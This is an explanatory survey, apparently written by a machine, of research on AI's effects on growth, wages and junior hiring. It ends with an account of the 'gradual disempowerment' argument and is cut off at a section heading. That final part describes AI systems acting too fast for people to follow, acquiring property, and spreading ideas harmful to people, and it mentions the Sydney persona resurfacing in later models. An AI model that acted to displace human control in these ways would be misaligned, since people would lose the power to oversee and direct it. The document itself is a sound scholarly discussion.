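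In that case, if all tasks count equally, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts done of each. To calculate it, divide one by the amount of each task, average the results, and divide one by that average. If the amount of every task is 1, output is 1. Suppose AI makes 20% of the tasks unlimited, while labour in each remaining task stays fixed. The unlimited tasks then contribute zero to the average, which falls to 0.8, and output rises to 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. Unlimited productivity in a fifth of the economy therefore makes it only a quarter larger. If AI makes 90% of the tasks unlimited, output rises tenfold, and most of that gain comes from the last few tasks.

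Jones and Tonetti give the general formula. If *s* is the share of national income that goes to the automated tasks and σ is the elasticity, output is multiplied by (1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) raised to the power σ ÷ (1 − σ). The results for a few values are:

| Share made unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 20% | 1.10 times | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
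| One third (about half of all paid labour) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use the row for one third to represent the automation of all cognitive work. They favour an elasticity of 0.3, at which unlimited free cognitive work would raise US output by less than a fifth. At 0.75, output would more than triple. The estimated gain therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody can observe directly.

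The calculation also leaves out what happens to the people who used to do the automated tasks. Suppose workers were initially spread equally across all the tasks, and those displaced moved into the remaining ones without losing any skill. When AI takes over 20% of the tasks, each remaining task gets 25% more labour, and output rises by 56% instead of 25%. At 90%, it rises a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Real workers can't switch that easily, but the difference shows how much of AI's possible gain depends on people's ability to change jobs.

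There is decent evidence that tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Most studies of capital and labour as a whole find elasticities of substitution below one, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the figure for individual tasks must be lower still. They also report that the share of American private business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. Computers became so abundant that their price fell faster than their use grew.

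When machines make everything else abundant, people who do the tasks machines cannot do earn more, because they supply what is still scarce. In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, Benjamin Jones (2026) uses such bottlenecks and price changes to argue that automation might help workers. He was writing the week after the payments company Block announced that it would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000 because of AI. In earlier work with X. Liu, he found that giving machines more tasks raises capital's share of income, while improving machines at tasks they already do lowers it. So workers would do best if AI became vastly better and cheaper at the tasks it had already taken over, and took over new ones slowly.

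### How long weak links might last

Jones and Tonetti use the same reasoning to simulate the future. If machines keep improving as they have across private business since 1950, yearly growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been on the old trend. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and then accelerates without limit before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

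Workers' share of income depends heavily on that last condition. If people remain indispensable for just 3% of tasks, labour's share eventually rises towards 100%, but if machines can do every task, all income eventually goes to capital. In the slower simulation, growth is almost identical in the two cases for about 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth statistics which outcome was coming.

These simulations are fragile because they rely on an uncertain estimate of how much of the economy's work was already automated. Jones and Tonetti got that estimate from ChatGPT's research tool, which put the share at 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They call this a "heroic measurement". They estimate that machines in private business improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but if the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1.

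*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that the two groups disagree largely because economists regard such bottlenecks as serious constraints. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario Jones presented, on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Firms can also get rid of a weak link without automating it. Streaming companies, for example, eliminated the video rental clerk's tasks by making the shop unnecessary. A model with a fixed list of essential tasks handles this kind of change badly.

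According to the disclosure printed with a Chinese translation of his article, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), Jones has been a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic since 30 June, on leave from Stanford. The company approached him when the article was already in proof. His forecast is much more cautious than industry leaders' usual predictions, so it is hard to read as promotion. He also warns that weak links could delay the benefits of AI and bring its harms sooner. An economy needs nearly all its links to work before it grows much faster, but someone who used AI to break one, such as the financial system, could do great damage immediately.

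### Comparative advantage and the one-dollar hour

Some people think human work is safe even if AI becomes better at everything, because of comparative advantage. David Ricardo used the idea in 1817 to explain why a country gains from trade even if its partner produces everything more efficiently. Similarly, a surgeon who types faster than her assistant still employs him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she doesn't spend operating. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe how some people extend this argument to a superintelligence that regards humans much as humans regard ants. It would still have better things to do than some of the work humans could manage, so both sides might gain from trade.

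This argument gives reason to think that some work would remain, but not that it would pay well. Suppose an hour of computing costs $10 and produces 100 units of care for the elderly, while an hour of human work produces 10 units of the same quality. Machine care then costs 10 cents a unit, so nobody who can buy it at that price will pay a human carer more than $1 an hour. Working 2,000 hours a year, the carer would earn at most $2,000, which is too little to live on in any rich country, and minimum-wage laws would usually forbid the job.

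The surgeon's assistant earns a decent wage because there is only one surgeon, who can work only so many hours. But companies can build more computers. If other uses of AI were so valuable that an hour of computing cost $1,000, the carer's hour would be worth up to $100, even if nobody's skills had changed. So comparative advantage protects wages as long as computing power remains scarce relative to demand. AI firms are trying to relieve that scarcity with what Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* calls "extraordinary investment plans".

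The carer is not poorer in every sense, because a dollar buys ten units of machine care, as much as the carer produces in an hour. If everything people needed became cheap in the same way, a dollar an hour might be a good wage. But housing, food and energy depend on land and natural resources, and Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that AI will not create more of either. Data centres may even bid up the price of some of these resources.

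### When machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what happens to wages as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to do everything people can. They split work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or recognising a student's expression, and rank these by how much computing a machine would need to do them. The limit of what machines can handle rises over time, and either people or machines can do the tasks below it.

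At first, automation helps workers in this model. Machines do the simple tasks and people concentrate on the rest, and because all the tasks are needed, human work becomes more valuable. Eventually so few tasks are left for people that some workers have to compete with machines on tasks both can do. Since workers can move between tasks, everyone's wage then falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work.

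This happens well before machines can do everything. If capital and labour are equal, measured by what they can produce, it happens once machines can do half the tasks. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, it happens at about 91%. In Korinek and Suh's illustration of an economy with that tenfold ratio, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of the tasks. Wages then drop by about 85% as the share of tasks machines can do rises from roughly 83% to 91%. Workers in such an economy could see decades of rising pay and conclude that automation was good for them shortly before their wages fell.

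The timing of a wage collapse depends on how fast automation advances relative to investment. More capital makes labour scarcer, so the collapse comes later if people save and build quickly. Korinek and Suh simulate several cases. If there is always a long tail of harder tasks, wages can rise forever at about the pace of the past century. If machines can do everything within 20 years, or within five, output grows about ten times as fast but wages collapse. In another case, AI quickly automates a large block of work and then stalls. Wages collapse at first, then recover once investment has caught up. Korinek stresses this case in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), warning that wages may fall if automation is too fast, even if it is never complete.

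Korinek and Suh's model leaves little room for Acemoglu and Restrepo's new tasks, because they argue that new jobs mostly recombine old mental operations. For example, when companies began hiring people to write prompts for AI systems, the work consisted of deciding what one wanted, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people could do long before. If machines can perform each operation, they can also perform the new jobs made from them. This seems right if AI can do every operation and combine them. Otherwise, new jobs may keep drawing on the operations that machines still do poorly.

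In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), Restrepo also assumes AGI and asks where the economy ends up. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may stay with people because computing power has more important uses. Fortune (2026) quotes his suggestion that much of the work people now do for pay "may never be automated", since growth may not depend on it.

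In Restrepo's model, many people could keep their jobs because the jobs do not matter enough to automate. Their wages converge to the cost of the computing power that could replace them, as in the example of the carer. Output grows with the number of computers while the number of people hardly changes, so labour's share of income falls towards zero, even if wages do not fall. For example, if machines do 1,000 times as much work as people and both earn the same for the same work, labour gets about 0.1% of national income, but every worker may still earn as much as before.

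Jones expects human pay to be highest in bottleneck tasks, while Restrepo expects the economy to automate all of them. Windfall Trust's brief also mentions research suggesting that people in these tasks may face the highest risk. High wages are an incentive to automate, so Jones's optimism about bottlenecks is safest for tasks that machines cannot do at any price. If a task hasn't been automated only because nobody has tried hard enough, high pay will attract the effort. In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) describe his results as predictions about a world that has AGI and abundant computing power. The results do not predict when, or whether, that world will arrive.

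### Preferring people

A common reply to all these models is that customers will still want humans to do some jobs that machines could do. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that if there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages keep growing even when full automation is technically possible. Jones mentions art, music and sport as examples. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, but people still prefer to watch humans play.

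When the point of a service is that a person provides it, a machine cannot supply it. This is a better argument than comparative advantage, because the people doing such work do not compete with a cheaper version of the same thing. Such a service is a permanent weak link, and in Jones and Tonetti's simulations most income eventually goes to labour even when the weak link is small.

But the preference has to be strong enough for people to pay for it, and it has to support many jobs. Audiences like live music, yet recordings ended the careers of many musicians who played in cinemas and restaurants. Sport and chess support only a few thousand stars. Korinek and Suh find a similar pattern when workers in their model differ in skill, with wages rising for a shrinking group and most workers losing heavily. Care homes with human nurses would be a more promising source of work than concert halls,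 but relatives would have to keep choosing them even if the machine alternative cost a tenth as much.

Some of the demand would also depend on law and custom. A country can require human judges indefinitely, whatever software can do. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation more generally could also bring workers significant gains, but the economy would give up a growing part of what it could produce.

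### Living from ownership

People could also live on income from owning machines instead of on wages. If AI did everything, total income would be enormous, and Jones notes that rich countries already redistribute a good deal. He also lists retirement among the good ways to spend time when there is less work. Many retired people live on savings and pensions and do not feel replaced.

The collapse of wages in Korinek and Suh's model is compatible with this. They assume a single household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When its wages fall, its income from capital more than makes up for the loss, so it ends up much richer. In reality, most people in rich countries get most of their income from work, and many own little apart from a home and a pension. For them the same change would be a disaster unless they received a share of the machines or of the tax on them.

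Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a public fund and pays every resident an equal yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. A fund that replaced wages would have to be far larger, and a country with no AI companies would need some claim on the profits of foreign ones.

Timing is also a problem, because workers can buy shares while wages are high but can't save enough to catch up once they earn a dollar an hour. A government could hand out the shares or the dividends later, but only if people could still make it do so when they no longer had their labour to bargain with.

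## What jobs data and forecasts show so far

Economic theory cannot tell us when AI would displace workers, so economists have studied payrolls, job advertisements and tax records to see whether it has begun to. Most find that overall employment has held up. They disagree about young people in office jobs, who seem to be having more trouble getting hired than they did a few years ago, and about whether AI is the reason.

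### A gap of 19%

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed group of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how many of their tasks language models could take over or speed up. Software development and customer service are highly exposed, unlike construction.

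Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown like the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 workers at the start). The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave 15%.

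Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. A general slump in the exposed industries is therefore a poor explanation, since it should have hurt older workers too.

The researchers found no sign of widespread job loss. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Young workers are too few to change these totals much. They make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them began in exposed jobs, so losing 11% of those in exposed jobs lowers total employment by at most about 0.6%.

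The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, both in exposed occupations and elsewhere. Layoff figures therefore miss most of the change. Base pay hardly diverged, although the payroll data exclude bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in some of these occupations.

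The best evidence that AI is involved comes from what people use it for. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its model Claude hand over a task or work through it with the model. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, by about 10% for each standard deviation of difference between occupations. It did not fall where users mostly work with the model, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster there. The gap also remains after excluding technology firms and computer occupations, or adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022.

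Young people's employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference is 9 points. The same comparison in a second sample of firms gives 6 points, which could be due to chance. If the pandemic damaged students' education, or if demand for graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, these smaller figures are better estimates of AI's effect. But AI may be hurting young graduates because it is good at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of that effect.

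Occupations exposed to AI had also boomed early in the pandemic, so some decline was to be expected. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth by mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. The end of the boom explains about 13 points of that fall, but not the other 17.

A more serious weakness is that the firms in the sample are not typical of the country, and few have under ten employees. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the estimated difference between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 points and may have been zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that government administrative records show patterns by age and exposure consistent with theirs. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured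 what AI caused.

### Remote work as the rival explanation

Remote work spread through many of the same occupations shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and it could also make firms reluctant to hire beginners. People who work at home are harder to supervise and learn less from colleagues. In one field study of software engineers, sitting near teammates increased the feedback they received by 18.3%, and younger engineers were among those who gained most.

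*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested this explanation against AI. It used data on 243 million new hires from online résumés and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, from 2017 to 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI were largely the ones best suited to remote work (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical). A researcher who looks at only one of the two may therefore be measuring the effect of the other.

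When Lambert and Schindler analyzed AI exposure and remote work separately, a large difference in either (two standard deviations) predicted a drop of around 5 percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When they analyzed them together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They also found that juniors made up a smaller share of hiring in the years after 2021 and 2022 in firms and regions where employers had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in those two years.

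The timing suggests that AI did not start the decline in junior hiring. The Harvard economist David Deming said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the decline began about six months before ChatGPT's release. The New York Fed also notes that unemployment among young people started rising before AI spread widely. In a study by the economist Joshua Mask, described by Temple University (2026), new workers in occupations suited to remote work earn less than others, but exposure to AI has no consistent negative effect.

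Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hiring. Adjusting for remote work reduced their main estimate only from 18 points to 15. They also examined occupations that people can't do from home, some of which, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist, are quite exposed to AI. In this group too, young people's employment grew more slowly where exposure was higher. They think the two teams disagree because Lambert and Schindler used professional profiles and classified people as junior by their role and work history, whereas payroll records give a worker's age.

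AI appears to have had a smaller effect on unemployment. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people both with and without degrees, though graduates are far more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. Rost and Stephany note in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) that Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. But unemployment figures don't count a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a bar, or one who went back to university and isn't looking for a job.

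Research from other countries is also inconclusive. Rost and Stephany cite a study of 110 economies by Ando and colleagues, which found that job advertisements for occupations exposed to AI fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found that young workers in exposed jobs did slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance after accounting for remote work and the recession.

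The two explanations may also be connected. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic broke junior jobs up into routine, machine-readable tasks, which AI could then take over. Lambert and Schindler consider their result hopeful because, if remote work alone is to blame, managers can learn to train people at a distance. Better management would do less for someone whose tasks now go to software. The payroll data also count somewhat against remote work as the only cause, because the gap was still growing in the year to June 2026, while the main shift to working from home had happened by 2022.

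### Who actually uses AI: the Danish records

Most of these studies infer AI's effects from the kind of work people do, without observing who uses it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used Danish data on both, surveying 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linking their answers to official records of earnings and hours. They chose 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers, and compared people who used chatbots at work with similar people who did not, before and after chatbots arrived.

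The earnings and hours of the two groups moved together. By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effect of using a chatbot on either was very close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains.

Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. If AI were replacing junior workers, one would expect a larger fall at the workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The Danish finding is probably the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline.

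This evidence has some limits. About 40% of workers had used chatbots even where the employer did nothing to promote them, so the comparison is partly between more use and less. Firms that had not adopted AI might also have hired less because they expected AI to do the work later, or because competitors that use AI had taken their customers. Most importantly, the records end in December 2024, before coding agents became common, so they can't be used to dispute a gap that kept growing until June 2026.

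Work had already changed. Most chatbot users (85%) said they put the time they saved into other tasks. At workplaces with an active policy on chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. There were too few of these people to raise average earnings, and they may have been people whose earnings would have grown faster anyway.

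### Twice the code, but not twice the software

Software developers have gone further with AI than most people, so their work shows what can happen to the time AI saves. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product.

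The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase would have happened without AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output, and with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate was that AI increased output by 46%. Two stricter methods give average gains of only about 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically conclusive, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows as people use the tools more.

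The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped by letting software do much of the checking. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a person's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, which suggests that quality did not collapse, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. They also could not tell how much the added code accomplished.

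Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked software from coding through to release and download, in work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. A team still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. These steps are a weak link that limits the gains from faster coding, and part of that limit lies outside the firm, because AI does not give customers more time to try new software.

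Neither result implies that firms need fewer developers. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled while output per developer doubled, so the number of developers submitting code must have grown by about half. Some of the additional developers were probably managers who had written little code before. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in software the company had started since 2022 and by 12% in its older programs, though the 12% estimate is statistically uncertain. Many large organisations depend on old programs, so they may gain less than this company did. The company also set no limits on what its engineers could spend on AI tools, which made it an unusually favourable case.

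A firm in this position may still want fewer beginners. It can produce code cheaply but lacks people who can tell whether the code is good, most of whom have years of experience.

### How beginners become experts

Those people gained their experience by doing the sort of work that AI now does. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, describes this problem from his own career in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026). He estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's 35 people did when he ran it.

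He had worked there earlier as a junior under Bill Clinton, tracking economic data and drafting memos, reports and speeches for Joseph Stiglitz and Janet Yellen. He believes that AI, directed by people like them, could easily do 95% of that job. The other 5% was travelling with Stiglitz, which included finding him a new tie when he spilled something on his. As chairman, Furman briefed the president, testified to Congress and talked to other economists, and he does not think AI could do that for him. Yet he writes that he would not be the person he is without the junior job and its mentoring.

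He thinks seniority alone doesn't protect anyone. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, who spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions, are probably safer than senior economists at his old council who write analysis. He admits that the essay contains almost no data, and former colleagues objected to his claims. But the argument about training depends only on the weaker premise that AI can do much of what beginners do.

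Firms that need experienced people have a reason to keep training them, but a trained worker can leave. Lambert and Schindler describe a field experiment by the economist Amanda Pallais, in which hiring inexperienced workers showed every other employer how able they were. This helped the workers in the wider labour market but not the firm that had taken the risk of hiring them. Employers therefore hire fewer beginners than would be best for everyone, even without AI. When a beginner's output was worth paying for, it covered part of the cost of training. If AI produces the same output for a few dollars, the firm bears most of that cost itself, and its competitors can wait and recruit the trained workers later.

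German managers seem to think along these lines. In mid-2026, Rost and Stephany surveyed 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and information services. They asked managers to imagine a lasting need for more capacity, and randomly described the work as either standardised or requiring judgement and knowledge of the context. On a five-point scale, willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner averaged 3.2 for the standardised work and about half a point less for the complex work. So firms may still hire beginners they can trust with harder tasks, though people usually learn to do those by starting on easier ones.

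Most managers expected AI to make no difference to their hiring over the next two years, while 31% expected to hire fewer beginners because of it and 5.5% expected to hire more. For experienced staff, 25% expected to hire fewer and 10% more, although the researchers had predicted that firms would want additional experienced staff to supervise AI. Managers were more likely to expect AI to reduce their hiring of beginners if their revenue was falling and they expected it to keep falling (42%) than if their prospects were steadier or mixed (28.5%). Managers may find it easier to blame a hiring freeze on AI than on a shortage of customers, so some of the jobs counted as lost to AI may have been lost to weak demand.

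A shortage of experts would take years to appear. A firm that stops hiring 23-year-olds today will notice little until it needs experienced 35-year-olds in the late 2030s. By then AI may be able to do the senior work too, and the missing training would matter less to the firm, though not to the people who never got it. Firms would lose most if AI gets good enough to replace beginners but stops improving before it can replace experts.

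### Forecasts that differ by decades

Economists and AI developers disagree far more about AI's future effects than about its present ones. In May 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Humlum and Vestergaard contrast this with Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. One forecast concerns jobs and the other productivity, and machines can displace workers without saving firms much. But Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect under 5% of tasks, which is hard to reconcile with 20% unemployment.

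American payroll data up to June 2026 show nothing like Amodei's numbers, but his forecast runs until 2030. He did single out entry-level office work, where the gap has since widened.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and tracks their accuracy, has collected more systematic forecasts. In April and May 2026 it asked a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, when artificial general intelligence would arrive. It defined this as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert's forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

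The date assumes that AGI arrives at all, so the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%, treating the two median answers as one person's). A worker who is 25 now will be 49 that year. Even experts who sound calm beside Amodei therefore see a substantial chance that AI will outperform nearly everyone at office work during the careers of people now starting out. The institute has also warned that, judging by recent results on AI benchmarks, its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

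### Why the two sides don't converge

People disagree partly about what AI can already do. Furman complains that he still hears people dismiss it for making things up or repackaging Wikipedia, a criticism he thinks might have been fair a year or two ago of weaker models used badly. As an experiment, he built a system that takes a brief instruction and writes an economics paper in two to ten hours. Someone who has seen that will probably expect more from the next model than someone who last tried a free chatbot in 2024.

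People also generalise from the workplaces they know. Programmers at AI companies work largely on new software, with the latest tools and coworkers eager to use them, the conditions under which He and colleagues found the largest gains. An economist who studies Danish office clerks sees people save an hour and spend it on other tasks. Both observations can be accurate, but neither is a good guide to the whole economy.

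Sharing information does not remove the disagreement, though, because the two sides also disagree about how much capability would raise growth. Jones forecasts modest growth because he expects slow tasks to hold the economy back however capable AI becomes, so a better model would not refute his forecast. Technologists tend to assume that a sufficiently capable system will also handle the slow tasks, but nobody has yet been able to test this.

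In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to narrow a wider disagreement about whether AI might destroy humanity or its prospects by 2100. It paid people who were worried about this and sceptics with strong forecasting records to spend weeks questioning each other's reasons. At the end, the median estimate was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics, almost as far apart as at the start. Much of the difference came from broad assumptions, such as how fast the world usually changes, and few events before 2030 would have brought the two sides much closer. The same probably applies to jobs. People who see AI as the latest in a long series of machines can treat the 19% gap as a passing problem in recruitment, while those who see AI as a replacement for human thought can treat it as the start of wider displacement.

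### What today's figures leave out

Job losses are easier to see than job gains, partly because new firms create many of the new jobs. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) offers an account of why losses show up first, and separates employment at existing American firms from employment at firms that entered after 1978. The payroll study's main results come from a fixed set of firms, which excludes any founded after the study period began. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP has so few small clients that they may still be missing young people who now work at start-ups.

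Even a complete count would capture only the effects of AI systems that firms have had time to adopt. The Danish figures cover the chatbots of 2024. The American payroll data end in June 2026, and AI models released since then have had almost no chance to affect hiring. Steady employment and rising pay would also be little reassurance about later systems, because wages in Korinek and Suh's economic model rise steeply before they collapse.

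Extrapolating from one model to the next is hard even with excellent data. A study by He and colleagues had monthly records of how much each developer used AI, and three more capable models came out during the study. The researchers could not isolate the effect of any of these models, because developers adopted each one gradually while also using AI more. As a check, they repeated the calculation for August 2025, when no new model came out, and found an apparent effect as large as those of the real releases.

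## How people could lose influence after losing their economic role

People who stop earning wages could live on dividends or public payments, but only as long as somebody keeps making those payments. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that those in charge would have less and less reason to do so. In their view, governments, companies and cultures have served people fairly well partly because these institutions needed people to function. If AI takes over what people do for these institutions, people could slowly and permanently lose their influence, even if no AI system ever rebels against its makers.

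### The argument step by step

The argument starts from the claim that large institutions broadly give people what they want, though not always or fairly. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere, and partly without trying. For example, a government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated, whether or not anyone votes for it. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

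Once machines can do people's work, a strike no longer stops production, and a government can neglect its schools without losing revenue. Institutions also reward some harmful conduct, such as selling cigarettes, and AI systems could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. A company that grows rich this way can then pay for lobbyists and advertising, which spreads the damage. People end up disempowered, which the paper defines as being "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In the worst case they cannot feed themselves.

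History offers only weak support for the idea that people are treated well when they are needed. Plantation owners in the American South depended on the work of enslaved people and treated them brutally. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that institutions have done terrible things to people they needed. They claim, more modestly, that a society eventually collapses if it fails to meet its people's basic needs, and that AI could remove even this limit on mistreatment. Pensioners are harder for their argument to explain, although pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, most of whom expect to retire.

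### Richer workers with less say

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of national output, and pay for work has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. A shopper can buy coffee because many people work to supply it and because her job pays her. If wages collapsed, as they do in some economists' models, she would lose most of her influence over what the economy produces unless she had another income.

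Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to automate even if nobody wants this result. A firm that has people check every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but have few such obligations for AI. Students may stop training for occupations they expect AI to take over, which would leave firms with fewer people to hire. The shift could begin before AI can do whole jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working with AI will first outcompete people working without it, so the values expressed in a team's work could change while people still hold the jobs.

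Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. Relative disempowerment means that people stay as rich as before, or grow richer, while their share of economic power shrinks. Absolute disempowerment means that they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is rich. In the following invented example, AI raises output twentyfold while the labour share falls from 60% to 5%:

| | Before | After |
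|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 2,000 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 100 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 1,900 |
| Workers' share of income | 60% | 5% |

Workers are two-thirds richer, but their share of income is a twelfth of what it was. How much the smaller share hurts them depends on how much they need things that AI can't make more of, such as land. Suppose everyone spends a tenth of their income on land. At first workers spend 6 of the 10 spent on land and get 60% of it. Later they spend 10 of 200 and get 5%. Even if they spent their entire income on land, they would get only about 34% (100 of 290) and have nothing left for food. So workers can end up with less of anything in fixed supply even though they are richer. Kulveit and colleagues fear the same for energy and raw materials.

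The example treats workers and owners as different people, but a worker who already owns her house doesn't have to outbid anyone for it. The owners are also human, so the table shows some people losing power to others. For humanity to lose power, the owners must lose it too. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners could lose power if AI systems invest and trade too fast for anyone to follow, or come to own property themselves.

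### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as beliefs and habits that compete to spread. Until now, these beliefs and habits could spread only through people, which limited how harmful they could become. A good method of preserving food would spread because families who used it ate better, while a cult that told its members to stop eating would die out with them. If AI systems write and recommend ideas and repeat them to each other, an idea could outlast the people it harms. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes that dispute much of their paper, accepts this point.

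A pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily. One early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and developers trained later models on text that included these accounts. Sydney did little harm, but models from other companies can now reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting.

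People might not notice if human work became a smaller share of culture. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many of their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Similarly, human art could flourish while AI produced most of what people read and watched.

In the discussion below the critical notes, Kulveit argued that culture shapes what people want to pay for. He was replying to the objection that people with money would still decide which culture gets paid for. He pointed to anonymous social-media accounts whose owners have almost no money but, he said, influence what Elon Musk thinks. Another commenter doubted that the side with more AI would win. If a small share of the world's AI is enough to make content about as engaging as it can be, the commenter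 argued, groups that favour people could compete with 1% of the resources.

### A government that can manage without its citizens

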